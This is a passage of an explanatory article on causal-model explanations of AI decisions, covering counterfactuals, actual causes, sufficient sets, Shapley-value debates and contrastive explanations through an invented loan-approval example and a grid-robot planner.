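# Causal models as explanations of AI decisions, and how to put them in words users understand

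## What a causal explanation of an AI decision consists of

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. The term dates from 2004 and caught on after DARPA, the research agency of the US military, ran a programme under that name (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, 2023). Many of the field's methods show which parts of an input most influenced the output, using a heat map over a photograph or a ranked list of features. A causal explanation makes a stronger claim because it states what made the difference, and therefore what would have happened if something had been different. For example, it might state that a lender refused a loan but would have granted it if the applicant had had a steady job.

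Philosophers have long linked causes to "what if" questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the basic idea is that calling one event the cause of another means claiming that the second would not have occurred without the first. David Lewis popularized this analysis in 1973, and decades of argument since have cast doubt on every simple version of it. Work on AI mostly uses tools from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who writes causes as equations so that the answers to "what if" questions can be calculated.

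### A lender, three facts and a refusal

Take an invented lender. It uses a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from numbers tuned on past examples and not from rules that somebody wrote. The network receives three facts about each applicant, each of them 0 or 1: I for high income, S for a steady job, D for high debt. It approves the loan when

2I + S − 2D ≥ 1.

One applicant has no steady job, no high income and a high debt, so S = 0, I = 0 and D = 1. Her score is −2 and the lender refuses her.

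Outside the network, the three facts hang together. In this invented world a steady job always brings a high income, and so does any other source of money that the lender never sees, such as rent from a flat. Write U = 1 if an applicant has such a source. Then

I = 1 if S = 1 or U = 1, and otherwise I = 0.

This is already a small *structural causal model*: a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from its direct causes. The full definition, which *Position* (Karimi, 2026) takes from Pearl, has four components: the variables that the model accounts for (here income and the decision), the background variables that it takes as given, the equations, and a probability for each possible state of the background. The equations run one way only. Income depends on the job, so changing income in the model would not change the job.

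An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with the new value and leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill with its knob turned to high. If the flame is forced down to low by some other means, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high. Likewise, do(I = 1) gives the applicant a high income but still leaves her without a steady job.

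Intervening on something differs from observing it. A lender will find that many people with high incomes have steady jobs, but giving someone money does not give her a job. Pearl arranges the possible questions on a "ladder of causation", which Carloni and colleagues illustrate with a heating system. Questions on the lowest rung are about observations, such as how likely the flat is to be warm given that the heating is on. Questions on the middle rung are about interventions, such as whether the flat will get warm if someone turns the heating on. Questions on the top rung are about what would have happened, such as how comfortable the flat would have been if she had kept the heating off. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one rung almost never settle the questions on the rungs above. Even a lender with records of ten million past decisions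 cannot work out from those records alone what would have happened to this applicant. Someone also has to supply the equations, or at least some assumptions about them.

### Computing a counterfactual

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in this very case had some variable been different. The focus on a single case makes counterfactuals hard to establish, as an example in *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows. A player wins a dollar for guessing a fair coin flip correctly and loses a dollar for guessing wrong. Heads and tails each win half the time, so no experiment, however long, will find a difference between the two guesses. Yet a player who has just won knows for certain that the other guess would have lost. She can tell from her win how the coin fell, and she holds that result fixed when she imagines guessing differently.

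Pearl's procedure does the same thing in three steps, usually called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose the applicant asks whether a steady job would have changed the outcome.

1. Infer the unobserved background facts from what did happen. Her income is low, and any other source of money would have made it high, so U = 0. Her debt, D = 1, is on record.
2. Make the change, do(S = 1), and leave the other equations as they are.
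3. Recompute. The income equation now gives I = 1. Debt stays at 1. The score is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the network approves.

So she would have got the loan. If someone only alters the job entry on her form and runs the network again, the score is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and she is refused again. No change to a single entry on the form gets her score to 1, although a single change in her life does. Both calculations use the same network, so the difference comes entirely from the income equation, which describes the world. This difference is easy to miss because of how the field uses its terms. As Carloni and colleagues point out, researchers in explainable AI use "counterfactual explanation" for the smallest change to an input that flips the output, which need not involve a causal model.

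The first step hardly affected the answer for this applicant, since a steady job brings a high income whatever U is. It matters for a second applicant with a steady job, a high income and no debt, whom the network approves with a score of 3. Would she have got the loan without the job? She would if she has another source of income, because her income would stay high and her score would be 2. Otherwise her score would be 0 and she would be refused. Her file is consistent with both cases, so the best available answer is a probability. If other sources of income are equally common among people with and without steady jobs, that probability is the share of people who have such a source. This is why the definition of a structural causal model includes probabilities for the background variables.

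The steps work for quantities as well as for yes-or-no facts. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes a model in which Z is the sum of X, Y and an unobserved term. Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the unobserved term must be −1. Had Y been 3, Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

Researchers recommend the same method for much larger systems. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) deals with programs that generate video of how a road scene would have unfolded if a car had acted differently. The counterfactual is p(Y under a′ | H, F⁺), where Y is the resulting video, a′ is the alternative action, H is the scene so far, and F⁺ is the footage of what actually followed. Including F⁺ keeps the other drivers moving as they really moved. The simpler approach of giving the program only H and a′ produces a video drawn from p(Y | H, a′), which shows a plausible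 future but one in which the other drivers may behave differently than they did.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual in a structural causal model by these three steps, and stresses that the answer depends heavily on the details of the model, including how the unobserved factors enter it. In the loan example, a modeller who leaves out the link from job to income will wrongly tell the applicant that a steady job would not have helped, even after following all three steps correctly.

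The phrase "had your income been high" can be read in two ways. Pearl's reading changes as few mechanisms as possible. It means do(I = 1), with everything upstream left alone, so the score is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 and the loan is refused. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* takes its title from the other reading, which traces the high income back to its causes. The applicant may well think that her income would have been high because she had a steady job, in which case the score is 1 and she gets the loan. Both readings are acceptable in ordinary speech, so an explanation that doesn't specify which reading it uses can be correct and still leave her with a false belief.

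### The system, the causal model and the map

The loan form is an easy case because it has one box for each fact that the applicant cares about. Photographs and pages of text have no such boxes. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a three-part scheme for the general case. The same three parts appear, under various names, in all the methods that combine causal models with human concepts.

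The first is the system to be explained, called h. It takes an input and returns an output, and it need not be accurate. The explanation gives the causes of the system's output, which can differ from the causes of the fact that the output describes. For example, a photograph can cause a network to output "young" without causing the person in it to be young. Likewise, if the lender's network refuses someone who would have repaid in full, the explanation still has to account for the refusal.

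The second part is a causal model M over *concepts*. A concept is a property that people have a word or short description for, such as "steady job" or "grey hair". The set of concepts that an explanation may use is its *explanation vocabulary*. In the loan example, the vocabulary is I, S and D, and M consists of the income equation and any assumptions about jobs, debts and other sources of money.

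The third is a map, α, from the concepts to the numbers the system works on. For the loan, α only copies three facts into three inputs. For a photograph, it has to turn "the same man, but with grey hair" into pixels. No list of concepts fully describes a picture, so α also takes in a remainder, w. This covers the background, the lighting and everything else the vocabulary doesn't name, and it stays fixed while the concepts change.

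Bjøru and colleagues built all three parts for a network that sorts photographs of celebrities into young and old. To test the effect of a concept, they change it in M and let M determine which other concepts change with it. An image generator, serving as α, then produces the altered photograph, and the network classifies it. For one man whom the network had classed as young, grey hair was enough to change the classification to old, but glasses were not. They add that the generated pictures with grey hair were of visibly poorer quality, which may have contributed to the result. Whichever concept is tested, if α distorts the picture, the network can respond to the distortion, and the explanation will wrongly attribute the result to the concept.

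A map can also attach concepts to *internal variables*, the quantities that a network computes between input and output. A common technique is to train a small classifier to detect from these quantities whether a concept is present. This approach is attractive because the network is itself a causal system that engineers can inspect completely. Karimi treats it as a structural causal model, in which the layers and outputs are the variables and the particular input supplies the background. The model's equations are the program, so unlike those for jobs and incomes, they don't have to be guessed. But a large network has billions of equations, and Karimi concludes that people need a coarser model, which groups the small mechanisms into variables they can understand.

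Karimi also offers a proof that the true causal model is both sufficient and necessary for answering the core questions of explainable AI, such as "How can I change my loan rejection?" The necessity half is weaker than it sounds. Karimi defines a complete answer as one that matches the true model and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the questions, so necessity follows almost directly. Karimi calls the result a normative ideal and grants that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or anomalies. They are not enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan.

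### True of the system, and understood by the person

Bjøru and colleagues require an explanation to be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the system's output, and understandable to the person who receives it.

An explanation can easily meet one demand and fail the other. Any applicant can understand "If your debt had been low, we would have approved you", and it sounds plausible, but it is false. With D = 0 and nothing else changed, her score is 0 and the lender still refuses. If she believed the explanation, she might spend two years paying off the debt. A printout of every multiplication the network performed on her form would be completely accurate, but she could do nothing with it.

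The demands that an explanation be faithful to the network and easy to understand can also conflict. Bjøru and colleagues note that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it agrees with what they already expected. A designer who chooses explanations for ease of understanding will therefore tend to choose ones that confirm users' beliefs, whether or not the network works that way. Faithfulness alone does not protect users either, because users who misread a true explanation are misled as much as they would be by a false one.

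The loan example is simpler than a real network because its formula, 2I + S − 2D, is written down. In a real network, training adjusts many numbers until the decisions come out right, and the resulting rule is spread over internal variables that have no names. There may be no single quantity inside the network that stands for "steady job", and a quantity that strongly affects the decision may correspond to nothing the applicant has a word for. Anyone who wants to tell her why the lender refused her has to translate those variables into her words.

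## Building a causal model of the decision

The user's question usually determines what a causal model should represent. Karimi sorts questions about AI systems into three groups. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the data, so it calls for a causal model of the world the applicants live in. A question about how a network weighs income against debt calls for a causal model of the network's computation. "How can I change my loan rejection?" is a question about a single decision.

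Questions about a single decision tend to require the most modelling work, because answering them often takes both a model of the world and a model of the system, joined together. For instance, answering the applicant who wondered about a steady job required both the income equation and the approval formula.

### How much of the true model anyone can have

Karimi proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer the questions in all three groups. The proof assumes that no variable influences itself through other variables, and that no unmeasured factor influences more than one of the variables.

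The claim that the true model is also necessary is little help to practitioners, since any model they build will differ from the true one somewhere. Karimi compares the true model to the best possible predictor in statistics, which nobody has but which still serves as a standard. The comparison is limited because a predictor's mistakes show up when new data arrives, whereas nobody ever sees what would have happened to the applicant if she had had a job.

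A neural network's true causal model is available in its program, although it is far too large to read. In the world, the variables have familiar names, but the causal graph, which shows what affects what, is usually missing. *Causal discovery* is the attempt to infer this graph from data, and Karimi lists several obstacles. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A hidden common cause can make it look as though one variable causes another. Several graphs can also fit the same data equally well. For example, records of jobs and incomes are equally consistent with the theory that steady jobs lead to high incomes and the theory that high incomes lead to steady jobs, perhaps because money pays for training. A steady job would raise the applicant's income only if the first theory is right. An experiment, or someone who knows how people in the applicant's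 town get hired, might settle the matter.

Karimi therefore recommends building partial models from relationships that people already know, and checking how much the answers change when the model changes slightly. One reason to expect such models to be useful is that mechanisms tend to change one at a time. For example, if the lender raises its threshold, the link between jobs and incomes stays the same.

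Karimi reports that some critics doubt structural causal models suit human reasoning. They object that people think in terms of objects and forces, and ask questions such as "What if a reasonable person had acted differently?", for which there is no obvious variable to set. This objection matters little for a loan form, whose fields are already variables, but much more for a self-driving car, where someone first has to decide what the variables are.

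### A planner whose variables already have names

Deriving a causal model from a program's computation works best when the computation uses quantities people can name, as in a planning program. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed and Goldman, 2022) describes how to turn a planner's own calculation into a causal model.

Their planner works on a *Markov decision process*, a standard description of a problem in which an agent acts repeatedly and chance plays a part. It consists of the possible states, the available actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for getting there. A solution, or *policy*, names one action for each state. To find the best policy, the planner computes the value V of every state, meaning the total reward it can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards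 shrunk by a factor γ:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Nashed and Goldman illustrate the translation into a causal model with a robot that crosses a grid towards one of four goals.

1. Split the state into factors. The robot's state consists of its position (x from 1 to 9, y from 1 to 6), the time left before it breaks down (c, from 0 to 5) and the type of ground it stands on (t, which is normal, suitable for repairs or dangerous). Each factor becomes a variable. Each state becomes a yes-or-no variable that is true when all the factors have the matching values.
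2. Turn the choice of action into variables. The robot can go up, left or right, or repair itself, so each state gets four yes-or-no variables, one for each action.
3. Make every reward a variable. Breaking down for good or entering a dangerous square costs 10, and an ordinary move costs 1. Repairs earn R_C, and the goals earn R₁ to R₄.
4. Make every transition probability a variable. Most moves have certain results, but a move left from square (5, 3) lands on (4, 3) with probability 0.6 and otherwise on (4, 4). A move right lands on (6, 3) with probability 0.01 and otherwise on (6, 4).
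5. Make the value of every state a variable, with the formula above as its equation. If we write only the position for short, and both moves cost the usual 1, going left from (5, 3) is worth 0.6[−1 + γV(4, 3)] + 0.4[−1 + γV(4, 4)]. The robot goes left if no other action is worth more.

The variables go into two separate graphs. In the first, the factors determine the state and the state determines the action. This graph keeps the policy fixed, so it shows which facts about the situation affect what the robot does once it has a plan. In the second, rewards and probabilities determine values, and values determine the action, so changing a reward can change the plan itself. The arrows in this graph run from the future back to the present, because the value of a distant square helps determine the value of a nearer one.

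After building the graphs, the program looks for variables that could have changed the action if their values had been different. Suppose the robot is at (5, 3), the goals are worth 80, −50, −40 and 100, and a repair costs 1. The robot goes left. The rewards R₁ and R₃ are causes of this choice. R₂ is not, because the program considers values between −100 and 100, and none of them would have changed the move. Both probabilities, 0.6 and 0.01, are also causes. The routes to goal 1 contribute most among the future values, even though a left turn is more likely to take the robot to goal 2. These explanations are all correct, and they would suit people with different questions.

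The method can also expose a badly written objective. If a repair earns 2 instead of costing 1, the robot still goes left, but R₁ is no longer a cause. The robot now plans to repair itself repeatedly and never visit goal 1, which is presumably not what the designer intended.

Nashed and Goldman state most of the method's limits themselves. Rewards and probabilities can take any value in a range, so the program has to divide the range into steps before it can try alternatives. If the task has no fixed end, the values of two states can depend on each other, which creates a loop in the graph. The program breaks such loops by looking only a set number of actions ahead and deleting arrows, so the resulting model only approximates the planner. The exact search also tries so many combinations of variables that large problems need shortcuts such as sampling. Finally, the method needs a table of rewards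 and probabilities, which many agents today don't have.

### Experts draw the graph and data supply the equations

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A "model-free" agent learns what to do without learning how its surroundings respond, so its program contains no model of the world to read off. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a causal graph that people supply by hand.

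An *action influence model* is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action, so a variable can have several equations, one for each action that affects it. The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with nine state variables and four actions. In this model, the number of supply depots depends on the number of workers only when the agent builds a depot. People draw the arrows, and the program then learns the equations by regression from records of the agent's play. After each recorded action, it updates only the equations for that action.

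When a user asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks, the program follows the arrows from each action to the rewards at the end of the graph and compares the two chains. The agent has one supply depot, and the model calculates that three is the best number. The program therefore answers that building depots is more desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. In an experiment with 120 people, such answers helped users predict the agent's next move.

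A weakness of this approach is that the graph describes the game but not the agent's computation. The explanation relies on the assumption that the agent acts to reach rewards through the causal links people drew in the graph. If the agent had learned a pointless habit, the explanation would still give a sensible-sounding reason for it.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether their models can predict what the agent will do. In StarCraft, the best version was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. In four standard test tasks, the best versions scored between 70% and 86%. In a fifth task, with a walking robot whose actions vary continuously, the score was only 57%, and the researchers say their method cannot yet handle such actions accurately. Good predictions are necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient, because two graphs can predict the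 same moves and imply different reasons for them.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) replaces the hand-drawn graph with one that a program learns from data. The program draws an arrow from a present quantity to a quantity at the next moment if the first still helps to predict the second once all the other present quantities are known. Every arrow points forward in time, which settles which of two variables is the cause. The method assumes that quantities at the next moment don't influence one another, and an unrecorded variable could still make the graph wrong. To explain an action, the program simulates what will follow, discards weak influences and traces the remaining paths to the reward. The method also works with continuous actions.

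Yu and colleagues train the agent on the same causal model they use to explain it, and argue that this makes the explanations more faithful to what the agent is trying to do. The argument is partly convincing, because an agent that learned from the model's predictions is more likely to have a policy that fits them. But the policy is still separate from the causal model, and the explanations can only use the variables that someone chose to record about the environment.

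### A stand-in built from concepts

A photograph has no list of state variables, so other researchers start from concepts and learn a *surrogate*, a second model that imitates the one being explained. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) builds a surrogate that is a structural causal model.

The surrogate needs training examples labelled with concepts and a graph linking the concepts to one another and to the system's score. Experts can draw the graph, or a causal discovery algorithm can generate a candidate. A neural network reads each input and estimates a background term for every concept. Following the order of the graph, the surrogate then computes each concept from its background term and the concepts that cause it, and computes the score from the concepts that point to it in the graph. Training adjusts all the parts until the concepts match their labels and the score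 matches that of the original system. Someone can then set a concept to present or absent in the surrogate and see how the score changes.

Moreira and colleagues tried this on a classifier that identifies warblers in bird photographs and on models that flag fraudulent purchases. The simpler form of the surrogate missed the warbler classifier's score by an average of 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a surrogate that always answered 0 would miss by only about 0.13 on average if the classifier's average score is near the share of photographs that show warblers, which is about 13%.

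A more flexible form of the surrogate had an error of just 0.012, but it receives the original system's score as one of its inputs, so it can match that score without modeling what produced it. Both forms classified the bird concepts correctly only about three-quarters of the time.

Even a perfect match would leave two problems. Moreira and colleagues require the concepts to account fully for the system's behaviour, and admit that many tasks may not meet this condition. If the fraud model relies on something missing from the list, the surrogate can only attribute its effect to the listed concepts. Causal discovery will not help, because it adds arrows but not concepts. The graph may also be wrong, since surrogates with different arrows can give similar scores but predict different effects for the same intervention.

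*CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) takes its concepts from people. A program marks the parts of each photograph that most affected a classifier's output. Workers hired online then name the objects they see there and each object's colour and shape. In the experiments, 58 workers produced 565 annotations of 275 images. The researchers connected these concepts either with a fixed template, in which an object causes its colour and shape and all three may affect the label, or by running a causal discovery algorithm on pairs of concepts. They then used linear regression to estimate the strength of each effect.

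To test whether the method finds real causes, Biswas and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of kitchen utensils whose background colours they had deliberately skewed. Dinner cutlery mostly appeared on black, tea spoons on yellow and fish slices on green. For one classifier, the method listed black among the five strongest causes of "dinner cutlery" and yellow among those of "tea spoon". For "fish slice" it left out green and listed blue, which the researchers had added to a few pictures as noise.

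In a broader check, Biswas and colleagues compared pictures containing the supposedly strongest causes with pictures containing the weakest. The classifiers should have recognized the first group more often, but on average they did so in only 38% to 57% of cases, depending on the classifier and the method used to build the graph. The two methods also often ranked the concepts differently. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not capture a network's behaviour, and that the network may not use the concepts the workers named. Another problem is that the interventions take place in the regression, not in the network, so that step would not reveal a wrong arrow.

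The more recent framework of Bjøru and colleagues avoids the problem of imitation by testing its altered photographs on the original network, but it too needs a causal model over the concepts.

### Changing the input or changing the world

A builder who has a model of the system and at least a rough graph of the world still has to choose how to test a feature. The builder can change only that feature in the system's input, or let the change spread to whatever the feature affects in the world. Researchers have argued about this choice mostly in connection with *Shapley values*, a way of dividing credit from game theory.

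A feature's Shapley value is its share of the gap between the system's output for one person and its average output. The calculation starts with all the features unknown, fills in the person's actual values one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the expected output. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Researchers disagree about what to assume for the features that are still unknown.

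*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two yes-or-no features that are always equal. Each is 1 half the time, and the system outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above its average. To divide this ½ between the features, an explanation method has to fill in values for features it treats as unknown. If it guesses the unknown feature from the known one, the second feature reveals the first, and each gets a credit of ¼. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake, because the system never uses the second feature. If the method instead draws the unknown feature from the whole population, regardless of the known one's value, the second feature gets no credit and the first gets the full ½.

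Janzing and colleagues justify this by separating a person's real features from the values typed into the system. The two features may always agree in the world, but a user can type in any combination. The only causal assumption the calculation requires is that the inputs determine the output, so nobody has to find the causal graph of the world. At the time, the theory behind SHAP, a widely used program for computing Shapley values, called for estimating the unknown features from the known ones. As a shortcut, the program drew the unknown features from the population regardless of the known ones, and Janzing and colleagues argued that this was the correct method.

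In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Heskes, Claassen and colleagues reply that this leaves out something people expect from an explanation. They imagine a system that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. It is 13 °C on two days, one in autumn and one in winter. An explanation that covers only the system will be the same for both days, although 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

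They therefore set features by intervention in the world's causal graph, so that setting the season shifts the expected temperature. To illustrate the difference, suppose the yearly average is 11 °C, the winter average is 3 °C, the autumn average is 15 °C, and each extra degree brings ten more rentals. Both days are two degrees above the yearly average, so there are 20 extra rentals to explain.

| | Season's share | Temperature's share |
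|---|---|---|
| Either day, system alone | 0 | +20 |
| Winter day, change spreads | −40 | +60 |
| Autumn day, change spreads | +20 | 0 |

Heskes and colleagues also reject guessing the unknown features from the known ones, because it credits features that are merely correlated with a cause. In the example with two equal features, their method would credit the unused feature only if it caused the used one in the world. If the used feature caused the unused one, or if both had a common cause, the unused feature would get no credit, as Janzing and colleagues recommend. The two sides disagree about features that the system ignores but that affect something it uses.

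Both approaches have drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that changing inputs independently can produce cases unlike anything in the data. In the invented world of the lender example, a steady job always brings a high income, so a form with a steady job and a low income describes no applicant. The training data included no such form, so the network's answer to it may mean very little.

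Letting changes spread avoids many impossible combinations, but it requires at least part of the causal graph of the world, and any mistakes in the graph carry over into the explanation. Heskes and colleagues show how much the graph can matter in a variant of the method that gives causes priority over their effects. In their example, the system outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and each input then gets a credit of ¼. Assuming only that the first input comes before the second, with no influence between them, changes the credits to 0 and ½.

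A more recent review of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), treats the options as answers to different questions. It considers independent changes natural for debugging and for learning how a system works. It recommends guessing unknown features from known ones when the aim is to measure how much a feature helps with prediction, and asks researchers to state which version they compute. These labels need checking. Moreira and colleagues, for example, call their concept scores "total" effects, which should include effects that pass through other concepts, but the procedure they describe holds the predictions for those concepts fixed.

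An engineer who wants to know whether a network uses the job entry in a loan application should change that entry alone. An applicant who is thinking of taking a job needs the other entries it would affect, such as her income, to change too. Even then, she can't learn from a causal Shapley value whether she would have got the loan with that job. The value divides credit for a score among the inputs by averaging over other people's circumstances, but answering her question requires working out her own background facts first.

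## Computing an explanation from the causal model

A finished causal model yields many explanations of the same decision, and several can be true at once. The lender's refusal has few enough to show them all, because there are only seven ways to change three yes-or-no facts. The table gives the applicant's score after each change. The lender approves applicants who score 1 or more.

| What changes | On the form only | In her life |
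|---|---|---|
| Job | −1, refusal | 1, approval |
| Income | 0, refusal | 0, refusal |
| Debt | 0, refusal | 0, refusal |
| Job and income | 1, approval | 1, approval |
| Job and debt | 1, approval | 3, approval |
| Income and debt | 2, approval | 2, approval |
| All three | 3, approval | 3, approval |

The middle column shows the outcome after someone edits the entries and runs the network again. The right-hand column shows the outcome when they also apply the income equation. The outcomes differ only in the first row, which is the one she asked about.

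The middle column also shows that the lender refuses whenever at least two of the three facts count against the applicant, no matter which two. This amounts to a majority vote, which is hard to see in the formula because the weights in 2I + S − 2D make income and debt look twice as important as the job. An explanation that listed the weights would therefore mislead users about the decision, even though it would describe the score accurately.

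The job matters more in her life than either of the other facts. Anyone with a steady job also has a high income and scores at least 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so this lender refuses only people without a steady job.

### Which facts caused the refusal

Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use, a fact caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. None of the three facts on the form passes this test. The lender would still have refused her if any one of the low income, the missing job or the high debt had been absent. The test therefore implies that nothing caused the refusal, which is absurd.

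*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from a well-known example of the same problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test, although everyone agrees that she broke the bottle. Halpern's solution is to hold some facts at their actual values while imagining the change. In this case, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't shatter.

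This gives a definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The facts are true and the outcome occurred.
2. With other values for those facts, and possibly with some further variables held at their actual values, the outcome would not have occurred.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

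Editing one entry on the form already holds the other two at their actual values, so no single fact qualifies as a cause. Each pair does, as the table shows, so the refusal has three causes: low income with no job, low income with high debt, and no job with high debt. Halpern calls each member of such a set "part of a cause" and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts.

In her case, one cause is the missing job alone, and the other is low income together with high debt. The third condition rules out the pairs that include the missing job.

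Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2008) uses a looser definition, which lets other variables take values they never had, within limits. If the form had said "steady job", a high income would have turned the refusal (−1) into an approval (1), so the low income counts as a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so do the missing job and the high debt. Halpern proves that the old and new definitions agree about any single fact that passes the but-for test, so they agree about the job in her life. They disagree when there are more facts against the applicant than were needed for a refusal.

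Halpern doesn't claim to have found the correct definition, and knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is correct. But the stricter definition is safer for this applicant. Under the looser definition, the lender can truthfully say "your high debt caused the refusal", which encourages her to pay off the debt even though she would still be refused.

### Facts that are enough for a refusal

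Another way to explain the refusal is to find a *minimal sufficient set*, a smallest set of facts that settles the outcome whatever the remaining facts are. Each pair of her three facts does this:

- With a low income and no job, the score is −2D, which is at most 0.
- With a low income and a high debt, it is S − 2, which is at most −1.
- With no job and a high debt, it is 2I − 2, which is at most 0.

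No single fact is enough. An applicant with a low income on the form but a steady job and low debt scores 1. An applicant with no job but a high income and low debt scores 2, and one with high debt but a job and a high income scores 1.

These are the same pairs that came out as causes on the form, but that is a peculiarity of majority votes. Imagine a stricter lender who approves only applicants with nothing against them. Each of her three facts would then be enough for a refusal, and yet she would have to change all three to get the loan. A sufficient set tells her why the refusal was bound to happen. To learn what would have prevented it, she needs a *counterfactual change*, a smallest set of changes that gives a different outcome. Here that means two entries on the form, or one job in her life. (Researchers also look for minimal sets of concepts inside a network, by erasing concepts and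 watching the output.)

The phrase "whatever the remaining facts are" can cover every form that someone could type in or only the people who actually apply, and whoever states a sufficient set should say which. In the invented world, nobody has both a steady job and a low income. Every actual applicant with a low income therefore also lacks a steady job, and a low income guarantees refusal. A program that searches the lender's past decisions for sufficient facts will report "low income", and no past decision will contradict it, even though raising her income would have brought her only to 0.

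### What the hearer already knows

Halpern and Pearl distinguish explaining from listing causes, because an explanation supplies the facts that a particular person is missing. In an example they borrow, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his work needs to hear that asbestos fibres cause lung cancer, while someone who already knows about asbestos needs to hear where he worked.

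They make this exact by describing a person's knowledge as a set K, which contains every situation that she considers possible. A set of facts explains an outcome, relative to K, under four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every situation in K, so she already accepts that it happened.
2. In every situation in K where the facts are true, they caused the outcome.
3. No smaller set of facts meets the second condition.
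4. The facts are true in some of the situations in K and false in others, so hearing them teaches her something.

Suppose the applicant knows the formula but not what the lender has on file about her. A refusal leaves four possible files. All three facts are against her in one of them, and exactly two are against her in each of the others. Halpern and Pearl say that their scheme can use a different definition of cause. With Halpern's stricter definition, the explanations are the three pairs of facts.

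If she knows that her debt is high, she already knows one of the two facts in two of those explanations. Learning either of the other two facts, that the file shows a low income or that it shows no steady job, is enough for her to see that the lender had to refuse her. If she knows all three facts and the formula, the fourth condition fails and there is nothing left to explain. Halpern and Pearl accept this consequence, since such a person already knows why the event happened.

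Under the 2008 paper's looser definition of cause, a single fact such as "your debt is high" would count as a complete explanation, even when the applicant knows nothing about her file. The second condition does use the phrase "sufficient cause", but there it means a cause that may include superfluous facts, not a fact that guarantees the outcome. An implementer who follows the 2008 wording exactly will get shorter explanations than an applicant needs.

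Real applicants are mostly in the opposite position, since they know their own jobs and debts but have never seen the formula. A more general version of the definition covers them by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. This lender could tell an applicant that two marks against anyone are enough for a refusal, which would teach her more than a list of her own circumstances.

### Refused rather than what?

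People who ask why something happened usually expected something else. In *Contrastive explanation*, Miller (2021) calls what happened the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. The idea that explanations compare the two comes from philosophy and psychology. Miller had earlier surveyed more than 250 papers in those fields on how people explain things to each other.

Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of settings for the same variables. The first setting gives the variables' actual values, which helped cause the fact. The second gives values that would have helped cause the foil. Each variable must have a different value in each setting, a requirement that comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who called it the difference condition. The pair must also include as many variables as these conditions allow.

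Miller's example is a program that identifies small animals from their features. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. All of the bee's features caused the output "bee", since changing any of them would have changed the output. But if someone asks why the program output "bee" rather than "fly", the answer should mention only the stinger and the four wings.

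The philosopher Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound event. Miller sides with Lipton's reply, and the example shows why. Someone who can see only the four wings can say why the animal is a bee rather than a fly, but she can't say what made the program output "bee" without all the other features.

The foil adds nothing to the table of changes when there are only two possible outcomes, as at the lender, but it matters when there are more. Suppose the lender also makes small loans to people who score exactly 0. "Why did you refuse me rather than offer a small loan?" now has two one-fact answers, her low income and her high debt, because changing either would have brought her score to 0. The answer to "Why did you refuse me rather than give me the full loan?" is still that she needed two different entries on the form,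 or a job. A lower debt alone would have got her the small loan but not the full one, so if she is told only that a lower debt would have helped, she can't tell which loan is meant.

Miller also covers questions that compare two real cases, such as "Why did you refuse me but approve my neighbour?" Miller knew of no earlier work in explainable AI on such questions, although doctors in one study of a diagnostic system had asked to see past patients with similar symptoms and possibly different diagnoses. Here, too, the answer cites only differences. Suppose the neighbour also has no steady job, but has a high income from rent and little debt. The contrastive answer then cites income and debt. It omits the missing job because both applicants lack one, even though a job is the one change that would have got the refused applicant her loan. A correct comparison with somebody else can therefore draw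 her attention away from the fact she could use. Miller's proof that the definitions are consistent with one another does not rule this out.

### When the answer is a probability

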